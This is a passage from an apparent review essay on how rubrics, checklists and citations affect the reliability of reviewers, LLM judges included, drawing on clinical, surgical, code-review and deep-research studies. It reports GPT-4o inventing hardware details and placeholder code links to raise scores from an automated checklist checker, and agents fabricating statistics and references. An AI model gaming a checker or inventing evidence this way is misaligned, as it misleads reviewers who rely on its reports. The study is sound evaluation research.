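The quality of the human standard may explain much of this difference. The experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.353 on the easier tasks and 0.519 on the harder ones, and no judge can closely match a standard this noisy. But the cause remains uncertain because the two tests also differed in format, with one requiring a choice and the other a score. The judges were also models from 2024 and early 2025, most of them small, and stronger judges may need a checklist less.

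Furuhashi and colleagues also found that many of the checklist items that did not track the experts' scores overlapped with criteria people had written for the same tasks. The experts, in their scoring, may therefore have given little weight to things that people consider important when asked to write criteria. An LLM judge that follows such a checklist will look less accurate if it is measured only against overall human scores.

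### How judges can agree more without becoming more accurate

Rubrics can increase agreement simply by getting reviewers to score the same things. Song and colleagues had three LLM judges write their own rubrics for each writing task and then score the work of two models. The average correlation between judges was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when all three had to use the same five headings (content, style, structure, language and creativity) but still wrote their own criteria under each.

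That increase of 0.38 is about 62% of the final figure, so the paper claims that a rubric's structure accounts for 62% of the judges' agreement. Then sharing a complete rubric, written by one of the judges, raised agreement on one model's work but lowered it on the other's.

Song and colleagues conclude that much of the reported agreement between judges is an artifact of the shared rubric. More charitably, the rubric may just get the judges to answer the same question. If one teacher grades an essay for style and another for evidence, they will often disagree even if both grade well.

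Han and Kim (2026) had human ratings, which Song and colleagues lacked. Their paper, *Agreement Without Alignment*, tests a way to repair unclear rubrics. An LLM editor split each rubric into clauses, and five LLM judges applied them to a sample of work. The editor then rewrote the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, using the judges' stated reasons and, where possible, examples of clear passes and failures. As a control, it also rewrote an equal number of other clauses. The editor never saw the human ratings.

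On SummEval, a collection of news summaries with expert ratings, the repair worked as far as agreement between judges was concerned. Krippendorff's alpha increased by 0.069, from 0.577 to 0.646, while rewriting the other clauses left it almost unchanged at 0.572. But the judges came no closer to the experts. Their agreement with the expert ratings, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.037 to 0.021. A small gain or loss is still possible, but a gain as large as the increase in alpha is not plausible. (The two statistics have different scales, so this comparison is only a rough one.)

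Clarifying a rubric could lead judges to agree on the wrong interpretation. Suppose a clause requires a summary to contain only important information, and the judges disagree about whether background counts. The editor rules that it does not, and the judges follow the ruling. If the experts had counted background as important, the judges now agree with each other but not with the experts. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find unclear clauses, and a small set of human ratings or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean.

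The results for the control weakly support the same conclusion. On all three collections in the study, agreement with people was slightly lower after the editor rewrote the contested clauses than after it rewrote the others (0.494 versus 0.516 on SummEval). All three confidence intervals include zero, so the differences may be due to chance.

On the other two collections, HealthBench and a set of chatbot conversations called USR, even agreement between judges did not improve by 0.05, the threshold Han and Kim had set in advance for a meaningful effect. The editor changed only 5 of HealthBench's 34 criteria, and these applied to 15% of the cases, so any effect there would have been diluted. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, which may have made it easier for the judges to read the new clauses the same way.

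### Checklists and global ratings in clinical examinations

Medical educators debated these questions long before LLMs existed. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), a trainee works through a set of stations, often with an actor playing the patient. Examiners tick off items on a checklist, such as whether the trainee asked about allergies, or give a global rating of the performance, and many do both.

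The best-known objection to checklists is that they can score experts below beginners. *A Comparison of Checklist and Domain-Based Ratings* (Mahmoud, 2023) recounts a 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues in which experienced physicians scored lower than residents and clinical clerks on checklists, but higher on broader ratings. Beginners tend to gather a lot of information without much structure, while experts go straight to the questions that matter. A checklist that awards a point for each question asked therefore favors the beginner.

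Mahmoud's own comparison, with 71 final-year students in Riyadh, makes the choice of method look less important. Checklist scores and ratings on four broad domains had a rank correlation of 0.858. However, the same examiner gave both scores at each station, so a halo effect could have raised the correlation. Because the students were all at the same stage of training, the study also could not test whether either method detects expertise.

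Two studies that scored the same performances with both a checklist and a global rating reached nearly opposite results. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* (Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues, 2014) studied 144 residents in the Netherlands who each treated a simulated emergency patient. Raters used the checklist to mark whether critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, were correct and timely. They also gave a global score from 1 to 10. To measure agreement, eight raters watched videos of 22 residents.

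*Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography* (Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika, 2013) describes a Danish study in which 45 physicians at three levels of experience scanned the same healthy man's heart with ultrasound. An expert who did not know who had made each scan gave it a global rating from 1 to 5, then graded it with a checklist worth up to 440 points. A second expert graded ten of the scans.

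| Measure | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency care: agreement between raters (ICC) | 0.30 for "correct", 0.39 for "timely" | 0.50 |
| Emergency care: correlation with a knowledge test | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Heart ultrasound: agreement between raters (ICC) | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| Heart ultrasound: rank correlation with level of experience | 0.74 | 0.76 |

In the emergency course, raters with different medical backgrounds disagreed about whether the checklist items were relevant. Dankbaar and colleagues think this is why the checklist did so badly. They estimate that judging correctness reliably would take 13 raters with the checklist and 4 with the global scale. Checklist scores also depended more on the case. In one of the four cases, a trauma patient, residents met only 40% of the checklist items on average, compared with 92% to 96% in the other three, yet their global scores were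 about the same as everyone else's. Either the checklist was too strict here or the global raters overlooked real failures, and we can't tell which from the study.

The ultrasound raters' task was better suited to a checklist, because they were grading stored images and national guidelines already specified which images a scan should include. Their checklist was also closer to a detailed rubric than to a list of boxes to tick, since most of its points came from grading the quality of each image from 1 to 5.

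The checklist's advantage in agreement may be smaller than it looks. When Nielsen and colleagues used mean checklist scores instead of totals, agreement between the raters fell from 0.95 to 0.66, close to the 0.61 for the global rating. A missing image counts as zero in the total, so the 0.95 may come partly from raters easily agreeing on which images are missing. The correlation with experience, the measure closest to accuracy, was practically equal for the two methods.

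Trainees usually know how examiners will score their clinical examinations, so these examinations are an imperfect test of work that wasn't tailored to the scoring method. Mahmoud cites a study by McIlroy and colleagues in which students who expected a checklist did better on the checklist and worse on broader ratings than students who expected ratings. The students who expected a checklist asked many closed questions to gather information, while the others asked more open questions and paid more attention to their relationship with the patient.

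### Rating whole answers or single sentences

Reviewers can also divide up the work they are judging instead of the criteria. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third written by physicians and the rest by GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They rated some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time.

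The physicians' agreement on correctness was 0.74 when they rated whole answers and 0.90 when they rated sentences. Their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 for whole answers to 0.32 for sentences. This makes sense, because a physician can check a claim about a drug dose by itself, but a sentence that looks irrelevant alone may be needed for the next one. Agreement on risks was low with both methods. Rating sentences one by one is a poor way to notice a missing warning, because the warning isn't in any of them.

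These figures measure only agreement, and the statistic may overstate agreement on the sentence ratings. Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which corrects for chance as if every verdict were equally likely. Unlike Krippendorff's alpha, it stays high when reviewers pass nearly everything. Most single sentences in these answers may well have been correct, which would make high agreement easy to reach.

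Rating an answer sentence by sentence took about 7.7 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for rating it as a whole. Much of the extra time may be avoidable, because ratings based on three sentences per answer had a correlation above 0.8 with ratings based on six. When GPT-4o was the judge, rating by sentence improved its agreement with the physicians less than it had improved the physicians' agreement with one another, but it may still have reduced GPT-4o's preference for longer answers.

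### When a rubric is worth using

A rubric is most likely to improve accuracy when its author knows the right answer and the reviewer does not. This fits the results on LLMBar and Lin's finding that LLM judges agreed much less without the official answer. If the rubric's author doesn't know what a good answer looks like either, reviewers all follow the same guesses, and their agreement is little evidence that their scores are accurate.

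An expert should also be able to list the requirements before seeing the work, as with the images in a heart scan or the documents needed to close a sale. Persuasiveness can't be reduced to such a list, because a brief can make every expected argument and still fail to persuade. For work of that kind, a reviewer could read the criteria as a reminder and then compare two outputs as wholes. *JudgmentBench* proposes this combination but does not test it.

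Rubrics plausibly help reviewers with less expertise most, since experts can supply their own criteria, but there is little direct evidence for this. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers with three years of experience or less matched the intended order in 64.9% of pairs when they used the rubric, compared with 50.6% for those with 20 years or more. But there were only three junior lawyers, and they did even better with comparisons, at 74.6%. Everyone in the study was a lawyer, so it didn't test how much a rubric would help someone without legal training.

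Some decisions need more than a ranking. A comparison can show that one memo is better than another without showing that either is good enough to send to a client. Rubric scores can be compared with a pass mark, although the right pass mark depends on how harsh the reviewer is. A student who appeals a grade will also want to know where they lost points, and Mahmoud notes that global ratings are harder to defend when challenged.

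Which method is faster also depends on the number of answers. The lawyers saved time with comparisons partly because each task had only three answers, which meant three rubric scores or three comparisons. At the median speeds in *JudgmentBench*, scoring ten answers with a rubric would take about 47 minutes, while comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86. A Bradley–Terry model can rank the answers from fewer pairs, but the ranking is then less certain.

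Separate verdicts with reasons also make a reviewer's mistakes easier to find. Before their main experiment, Han and Kim tested their judges on a HealthBench criterion that an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. They invented an answer that did nothing but ask for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the answer broke the rule, then marked the criterion as met. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict but returned only a score, so Han and Kim could not tell whether it had also recognized that the answer broke the rule.

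## Checklists for finding errors, and boxes ticked without checking

Examiners use checklists to score trainees, but reviewers also use them to find errors, and teams use them to record that they carried out certain steps. A programmer reviewing code, for example, might go through a list of common security flaws. Such a list is useful only if it leads the reviewer to errors they would have missed. When a nurse ticks boxes during an operation, other people rely on the ticks without having watched the work, so the ticks have to be true.

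### How a list can help or hinder a search

A checklist item helps when it makes reviewers check something they would have skipped. Someone reading a research memo for its argument may never notice that a percentage has no sample size, but an item about sample sizes prompts them to check every percentage. This works only if the list's author foresaw the error and the reviewer can recognize it on sight.

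A list can also make a search worse. A reviewer may stop after the last item, even if the memo contains a kind of error that the list omits. A reviewer with 30 minutes to check 20 items has 90 seconds per item and no time to look for anything else.

Many reassuring answers on a checklist can also make a serious warning seem less important. Suppose an auditor checks a company against 20 warning signs of fraud and finds two: the chief executive overrides the accounting controls, and sales jump in the last week of every year. Those two signs could justify a full investigation, and an auditor without the list might have focused on them, but the 18 clean answers may make the company look fairly safe.

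### A security checklist for code review

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of a checklist from the effect of simply telling reviewers what to look for. The 150 participants, most of them experienced developers, each reviewed 160 lines of Java code that registered website users.

The researchers had planted two security flaws. When a certain database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also protected stored passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

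One group received no special instruction. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a vulnerability. Two more groups received the same instruction as the second, plus a checklist. The general checklist had 22 items, adapted from a 78-item list by OWASP, a foundation that publishes security guidance. The tailored checklist had seven items, all relevant to this code. Both lists covered the two planted flaws.

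| Group | People | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Instruction only | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| Instruction and general checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| Instruction and tailored checklist | 41 | 46% | 68% |

(The paper prints 61% for the last figure, but its own count is 28 of 41 people.)

The instruction made a large difference, and neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement. Counting both flaws together, reviewers found 12% of them without the instruction and 54% with it, about 4.5 times as many. Braz and colleagues describe instructed reviewers as eight times more likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. The comparison between instructed groups is less precise. With about 40 people in each, the results are compatible with a true gain of 15 percentage points from either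 checklist.

The participants' comments may explain why the checklists added so little. Of the 76 people who had a checklist, 32 found it helpful, and some of them went back to the logging code after reading the relevant item. But others had already found the flaws, and a few ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing their review.

Some reviewers also lacked the knowledge to use an item. One had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. An item such as "Is the hashing algorithm secure?" would direct this reviewer to the right line but wouldn't help them judge whether MD5 is secure, while "Does the code use MD5?" would supply the missing knowledge.

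The experiment's conditions favored the checklists, because both lists covered every planted flaw. The experiment also could not show whether focusing on security makes reviewers miss other errors, because the researchers had tried to remove all other defects from the code. Of the 522 people who opened the experiment, 357 did not finish it, so those who did were probably more patient than the average reviewer.

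Older experiments on software inspection, a more formal kind of review, had mixed results. They usually compared reading with a checklist to reading without any set method. In the studies that Braz and colleagues summarize, Oladele and Adedayo found that undergraduates with a checklist caught more defects and raised half as many false alarms. Akinola and Osofisan, who also studied students, found no significant difference. Porter and colleagues, as well as Lanubile and Visaggio, had people inspect written software requirements instead of code and also found no significant difference.

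Readers without a checklist in these experiments presumably still knew that their job was to find defects, so they were closer to Braz's instructed group than to the uninstructed group. This may be why the checklists often added little. A sentence that names the kind of error to look for takes almost no effort to write, so it makes sense to try that first and then test whether a checklist improves on it.

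### Two studies of the surgical checklist

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team is supposed to go through it aloud before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, asking about allergies and counting the sponges.

In *A surgical safety checklist to reduce morbidity and mortality*, Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009) studied a 19-item checklist in eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. According to Psych Safety's summary of the same name, the death rate fell from 1.5% among 3,733 patients before the checklist to 0.8% among 3,955 patients after it. Major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

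Because this was a before-and-after comparison, other changes in the same months could have contributed. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* notes that outcomes improved even though teams did not complete every item. It also describes a debate over whether the improvement came from the checklist or from an accompanying change in operating room culture.

Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and a policy in Ontario encouraged all hospitals there to do so. In *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues asked each hospital when it had started using the checklist and compared outcomes before and after that date.

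Fierce Healthcare's *surgical safety checklists may not improve patient outcomes after all* reports that the study's 101 hospitals performed 109,341 operations in the three months before adopting checklists and 106,370 in the three months after. The adjusted risk of death was 0.71% before and 0.65% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. Patient Safety Solutions reports that the rate of complications went from 3.86% to 3.82%.

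By a rough calculation, these figures are consistent with anything from no change in deaths to a fall of about a fifth, but not with the fall of nearly half that the original study found.

One explanation is that Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist without really using it. They claimed to use it in 98% of operations, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health questioned such reports in an editorial published with the study. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarizes his doubts. Other critics objected that most of the hospitals had not adapted the list to their own work, that staff received written material but no formal training, and that three months was too short.

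Another explanation is that Ontario had less room for improvement. Before the checklist, its death rate was about half the starting rate in the eight hospitals, and its complication rate was about a third of theirs. These gaps could reflect healthier patients, safer hospitals or different ways of counting complications.

The two studies are not enough to determine how much each explanation contributes. Poor use may well account for much of the Ontario result, but a government that mandates a checklist should expect some people to use it poorly.

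Later interviews support the suspicion about reporting. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus, Urbach and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anesthetists. They found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often documented it as complete when it was not. They chose interviewees to cover different professions and hospitals, so the interviews don't show how common this was.

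### What the record shows and what the cameras show

Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared the items ticked on the checklist with video and sound recordings of 45 gynecological operations in a Copenhagen operating room. The hospital's version of the checklist has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off in the patient's electronic record. The researchers counted an item as completed only if someone said it aloud at the right stage of the operation.

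| Item | Ticked in the record | Spoken at the right time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's identity, before anesthesia | 87% | 100% |
| Risk of major blood loss | 69% | 4% |
| Team introductions | 96% | 7% |
| Correct position of the patient | 96% | 0% |
| **Average over all 28 items** | **89%** | **47%** |

The teams did more than the 47% suggests. For example, they checked the anesthesia machine and the blood oxygen monitor but rarely said so. They also counted the instruments and sponges aloud in every operation, but usually too early to qualify. The researchers had reason to be strict, because a spoken check lets the rest of the team catch a mistake, and an early count may be out of date by the time the surgeon closes the wound.

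Other gaps are harder to excuse. A team can check a monitor in silence, but its members can't introduce themselves in silence. The record shows introductions in 43 operations, and the researchers heard them in three. (Some people may have introduced themselves earlier in the day.)

In nine operations, the researchers saw no final review at all, but the record lacked one in only three. The record therefore shows a final review in at least six of the nine operations that had none, a false-pass rate of at least two-thirds for the final stage of the checklist.

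The pattern of ticks also suggests that nurses sometimes ticked boxes in blocks. In 31 of the operations, the first-stage record was nearly full, with 12 of its 15 items ticked every time. In the other 14 operations, most of the items about anesthesia and equipment were blank. If the nurses had ticked each box as they heard the check, the gaps would probably have been more scattered.

The nurse who ticks a box often did not do the check, and can tick it just as easily if nobody did. The eight-item pre-incision review took a median of about 42 seconds. The study covers a single operating room, so the gap between boxes ticked and checks done may differ elsewhere.

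Some hospitals have the opposite problem, with the form on file but many boxes empty. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, another study of gynecological surgery, found the form in 93% of patients' charts, but staff had ticked every item in only 22% of cases.

The same paper cites research by van Klei and colleagues in which the odds of death were 56% lower when the checklist was completed, but not significantly lower when it was incomplete. Part of this difference may be due to the patients' existing risk, since teams probably find it easier to complete the checklist in calm, routine operations than in emergencies.

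### A model that checks authors' checklists

The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to attach a 15-question checklist to each paper. The questions include whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce its experiments and whether it reports error bars. Authors answer each question yes, no or not applicable, and write a short justification.

Before the 2024 conference, Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues offered authors a program that checked these answers (*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*, 2024). For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4 received the paper, the author's answer and the justification, then wrote feedback and marked the answer as fine or needing improvement. Only the authors saw the results.

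All 234 submissions that authors made to the program received at least 8 marks of "needs improvement" out of 15, and more than half received 12 or more. Warnings this common are little help in finding the papers with serious problems. On the ethics question, scores varied about as much between runs on the same paper as they did between papers, so they gave almost no information about the paper.

Of the 63 authors who answered a survey about the program, 70% found it useful and 70% planned to change something. The most common complaints were that the feedback was inaccurate (20 of 52 comments) or too strict (14 of 52). The authors had volunteered to try the program, and most did not return the second survey, so the approval rates may be too high.

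The changes were less impressive than the approval rates. Of the 35 respondents who described what they would change, 14 planned to improve the justifications in the checklist, which was the most common answer. Only six planned to add details about experiments, data or computing resources. In 40 cases, authors submitted the same paper twice, and in 39 of these they changed at least one justification. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Some of the added text may have been useful, for instance by pointing readers to the right section of the paper, but authors could satisfy much of the feedback without improving the research or its description in the paper.

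Goldberg and colleagues then had another model, GPT-4o, rewrite the justifications for all 234 submissions, leaving the papers unchanged. It had three attempts at each, with the program's feedback after every round, and kept the version with the highest score. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. Lucky scores can't account for the whole gain, because the researchers scored the chosen versions again three times.

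GPT-4o had invented some of the evidence. It described computer hardware that the paper never mentioned and supplied a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The checking model gave these justifications full marks, even though it could have checked the hardware description against the paper.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the overall gain came from inventions like these and how much from clearer explanations of what the papers contained. Current models are also far stronger than GPT-4 and might catch more of the inventions. Still, the original justifications were written largely without the checker in mind, and adapting them to it was enough on its own to make the scores a worse guide to the papers. A conference that used such a program to screen submissions would reward authors for writing persuasive justifications.

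### Finding unclear items through disagreement

Some false ticks come from unclear items rather than carelessness or deception. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) examines GRoLTS, a checklist of 21 yes-or-no items about how well a paper reports a statistical study that sorts people into groups by how they change over time. One such study might separate trauma survivors who recover quickly from those whose symptoms last for years.

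Five language models applied the checklist to 38 papers on post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) that human experts had already rated. The models' average agreement with the experts ranged from about 10% on one item to nearly 100% on others. Agreement was lowest on whether the paper included plots for each statistical model its authors had tried. The language models tended to answer yes if they found one plot, while the experts required one for every statistical model. The same confusion between "some" and "all" affected an item about the size of each group.

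The researchers used these disagreements to revise the checklist and consulted eight experts. They added examples to vague items. For instance, the models had accepted basic descriptive statistics as "information about the distribution" of a variable, so the new version mentions specific tests. The researchers also removed four items and split the one about group sizes into two questions, one about the final statistical model and another about all the statistical models tested.

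Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond what chance would produce, rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on the PTSD papers. It was also about 0.60 on papers about two other subjects, but the researchers had not tried the old checklist on those.

In the study by Han and Kim, clearer clauses made LLM judges agree more with one another but not with people. In the study by van der Kuil and colleagues, agreement with people rose too. For GPT-5 mini, the model closest to the experts, agreement with the human ratings rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters. The results may differ because van der Kuil and colleagues compared the models with human ratings when deciding what to change, while Han and Kim's editor never saw any human ratings.

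But some of the improvement would have occurred even without clearer wording, because removing items with low agreement raises the average agreement of those that remain. The researchers also converted the experts' old ratings of the PTSD papers to fit the new checklist instead of having the experts rate the papers again, and the conversion may have introduced errors.

The new checklist did little to help the models rank the PTSD papers by total score. The rank correlation with the experts' order averaged 0.52 across the five models before the revision and 0.55 after it (calculated from the published figures). GPT-5 mini's correlation fell from 0.63 to 0.41.

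Removing an item also leaves its subject unchecked. Two of the four discarded items covered the reasons for missing data and the participant characteristics related to it. If the people with the worst symptoms drop out of a study, the remaining participants can make recovery look more common than it is. The revised checklist still has an item on how the researchers handled missing data, but a paper can now get full marks without reporting who dropped out or why.

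## Requiring citations and quotations

Unlike a ticked box, a citation gives the reviewer a source to check. It also makes inventing a claim riskier, because an author without a real source must cite one that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim, and anyone who looks it up can discover this. The risk deters authors more when someone is more likely to check.

### Four conditions for a good citation

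Suppose a research memo says that remote work raised output by 12% and cites a paper. The citation has to meet four conditions.

| Condition | Example of a failure | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The source exists | Nobody ever published the paper | Search for the title or open the link |
| It says what the memo claims | The paper found 12% at one call center, not for remote work in general | Read the passage |
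| It is reliable | A company that sells video-call software wrote it to promote its product | Judge the methods and motives behind it |
| The author relied on it | The author chose the figure first, then searched for a paper that agreed | Look at notes or search logs, if they exist |

A program can do most of the checking that a source exists, but checking that it supports the claim requires reading it, and judging its reliability often takes expertise. The finished memo rarely shows whether the author relied on a source or added it afterward. A source added afterward can still support the claim, but an author who looks only for agreement will leave out papers that disagree, and checking each citation individually won't reveal the omission.

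Researchers mostly measure whether citations support the text, using two metrics. **Citation precision** is the share of citations that support their sentence. **Citation recall** is the share of sentences that their citations fully support, usually counting only sentences that need a citation. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues with introducing these metrics and showing that AI search tools frequently cite sources that don't support the tools' claims.

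Suppose ten sentences in a memo need citations. Eight have one citation each, and six of those citations fully support their sentences. Precision is 6/8, or 75%, and recall is 6/10, or 60%. If the author deletes all but the three safest citations, precision rises to 100% while recall falls to 30%. An author who attaches three papers to every sentence, hoping one fits, might reach 90% recall with 30% precision. An author can therefore easily raise either figure alone without improving the memo, and neither figure measures whether the sources are reliable.

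### Citations and trust

Ordinary readers seem to trust an answer more when it has citations, though they rarely look at them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT up to ten questions each, on any subject, and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Each participant saw either zero, one or five citations per answer. The citations were small numbers that showed a web address when the participant hovered over them.

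For 110 of the participants who saw citations, the experimenters ran a web search on the finished answer and attached the top results. The other 87 saw random links from earlier participants' questions. ChatGPT had not used any of these pages, so even the relevant citations did not meet the condition that the author relied on the source.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant. In an analysis that controlled for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random links reduced that gain by 0.27.

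These figures imply that random citations raised trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations. According to the paper's abstract, trust rose even when citations were random, but the paper never directly tests this small difference, which may be due to chance. In its only related test, answers whose random citations participants had checked averaged 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. The analysis also treats each person's ratings as independent of each other, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

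Participants checked citations for 193 (9.77%) of the 1,976 answers that had them. Of the 197 participants who saw citations, 83 (42.1%) checked at least once. But "checking" only meant moving the mouse over a citation number to see the source's address, so participants presumably opened and read sources for a smaller share of answers.

Participants also gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they checked. This is a correlation, and the most likely explanation is that people check what they already doubt, as Ding and colleagues had predicted. Seeing a random link didn't noticeably reduce trust in later answers.

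These participants were paid volunteers with little at stake, so professional reviewers may be more careful. However, *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found in a small survey of researchers that 76.7% of reviewers don't check references thoroughly.

An unchecked citation is therefore only a surface feature, because a citation to an irrelevant page looks as good as one to the right page until someone opens it. Yin and colleagues' experiment with fabricated citations showed that LLM judges can be misled in the same way.

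### How often the sources support the text

AI search assistants attach citations to much of what they write, as do "deep research" agents, which search the web in many steps and then write a long report. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to several commercial products in August 2025. About half were debate questions with a built-in slant, and the rest came from experts in various fields.

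| Product | Citation precision | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

Perplexity's results show why precision is not enough. More than half of its citations supported their statements, but it supplied only about one citation for every five statements, and the sources it listed supported almost none of its relevant statements.

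The exact figures are uncertain. An LLM judged whether each source supported each statement, and its verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human verdicts on a sample of 100. The software also couldn't read about 15% of the web pages, so some statements may have had support that the LLM didn't see. For Gemini's precision, the paper gives 50.3% in its table but 40.3% in its text. All of these products have also changed since then.

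An answer can support every statement with good citations and still present only one side of a debate. GPT-5 deep research had the best citations in the test, yet 54.7% of its answers to debate questions were one-sided.

*ReportBench* (2025) gives higher figures for academic survey tasks. Cited statements matched their sources 78.87% of the time for OpenAI's deep research agent and 72.94% for Google's. LLMs with web access judged 95.83% and 92.21% of the agents' uncited statements to be factually correct. A low support rate means that a reviewer can't use the citations to check the rest of the text, even though that text may be true.

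More recent results for open-source agents are no better. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured citation recall for the top three systems in a public ranking. Recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. This test used only 20 questions, and AI-Q scored 64.5% on a larger set of 50.

The systems failed in different ways. Most errors in AI-Q's final reports were citation errors, such as dropping a citation that the system had in its notes. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the original documents. These failures waste a reviewer's time, but the claims may be sound. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were claims that the material it had collected didn't support. It often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source. Its reports still scored close to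 MS-Agent's on general quality, so a reviewer judging them as a whole could easily have missed the problem.

Some links lead nowhere. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten models and agents. They counted a dead link as invented if the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine had no copy of the page from any date. By this measure, 3% to 13% of links were invented. (Some may have led to real pages that the archive missed.)

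The agent that supplied the most links also had the highest rate of invented links. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent supplied about 113 links per question and invented 13.3% of them. OpenAI's agent supplied about 41 per question and invented 3.5%.

When Rao and colleagues let three models check their own links with a small program and replace the bad ones, confirmed dead links fell below 1% for all three. The program couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because websites blocked it. It also tests only whether a page loads, so a model could pass by swapping a dead link for any working one. A working link may still lead to an unreliable source. In the same research, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's citations led to Reddit, a discussion site where anyone can post.

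### Invented references in papers and court filings

Authors have also been giving human reviewers invented references. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a court sanctioned a New York lawyer who had submitted a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Better data on invented references come from scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 111 million references from 2.5 million papers with scholarly databases. Some real references also fail to match, so the researchers used the failure rate before LLMs as a baseline and attributed the later excess to invention. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Their data ended in August, so they assumed the trend continued for the rest of the year.

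In August 2025, invented references made up between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three of the collections and 1.9% in the fourth, a social science archive. They were spread thinly across many papers rather than concentrated in a few. They also tended to list established researchers as authors, which probably makes them look more plausible.

Existing safeguards caught few of the invented references. An estimated 78.8% got past the moderators of arXiv, a large preprint site, although checking references is not their job. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review.

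Studies that checked suspicious references by hand show the same rise on a smaller scale:

- At three leading conferences on language technology, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found invented references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025, an increase from 0.28% to 2.59% of papers.
- At eight AI and security conferences, Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 1.61% of papers from 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% over the previous five years.
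- At SIGCSE TS, a conference on computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings and 17 in those for 2026.

One reference in the last of these studies had the title and venue of a real paper but entirely the wrong authors. The programs in the studies by Zhao and Xu compare only titles, so they would have accepted it.

Checking references by hand is slow. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 references that Xu's program had flagged, and found 739 of them invalid. But automatic flags alone are not a safe basis for accusations. In the study of language technology conferences, 2,256 papers had exactly one flagged reference, and only 123 of those papers (5%) contained an invented reference. Of the 77 papers with four or more flags, 59 contained at least one.

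### How many citations to check

A reviewer who can't check every citation can check a sample. Suppose that 4 of the citations in the 40-citation memo described earlier don't support their claims, and the reviewer picks 5 at random. The first pick misses the bad ones with probability 36/40, the second with probability 35/39, and so on. The chance of missing all of them is

36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.57

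so the reviewer finds at least one 43% of the time. Larger samples do better, but a single bad citation remains hard to find.

| Citations checked | Time at 4 minutes each | Chance of finding at least one of 4 bad citations | Chance of finding a single bad citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 minutes | 43% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 40 minutes | 70% | 25% |
| 20 | 80 minutes | 95% | 50% |
| 40 | 160 minutes | 100% | 100% |

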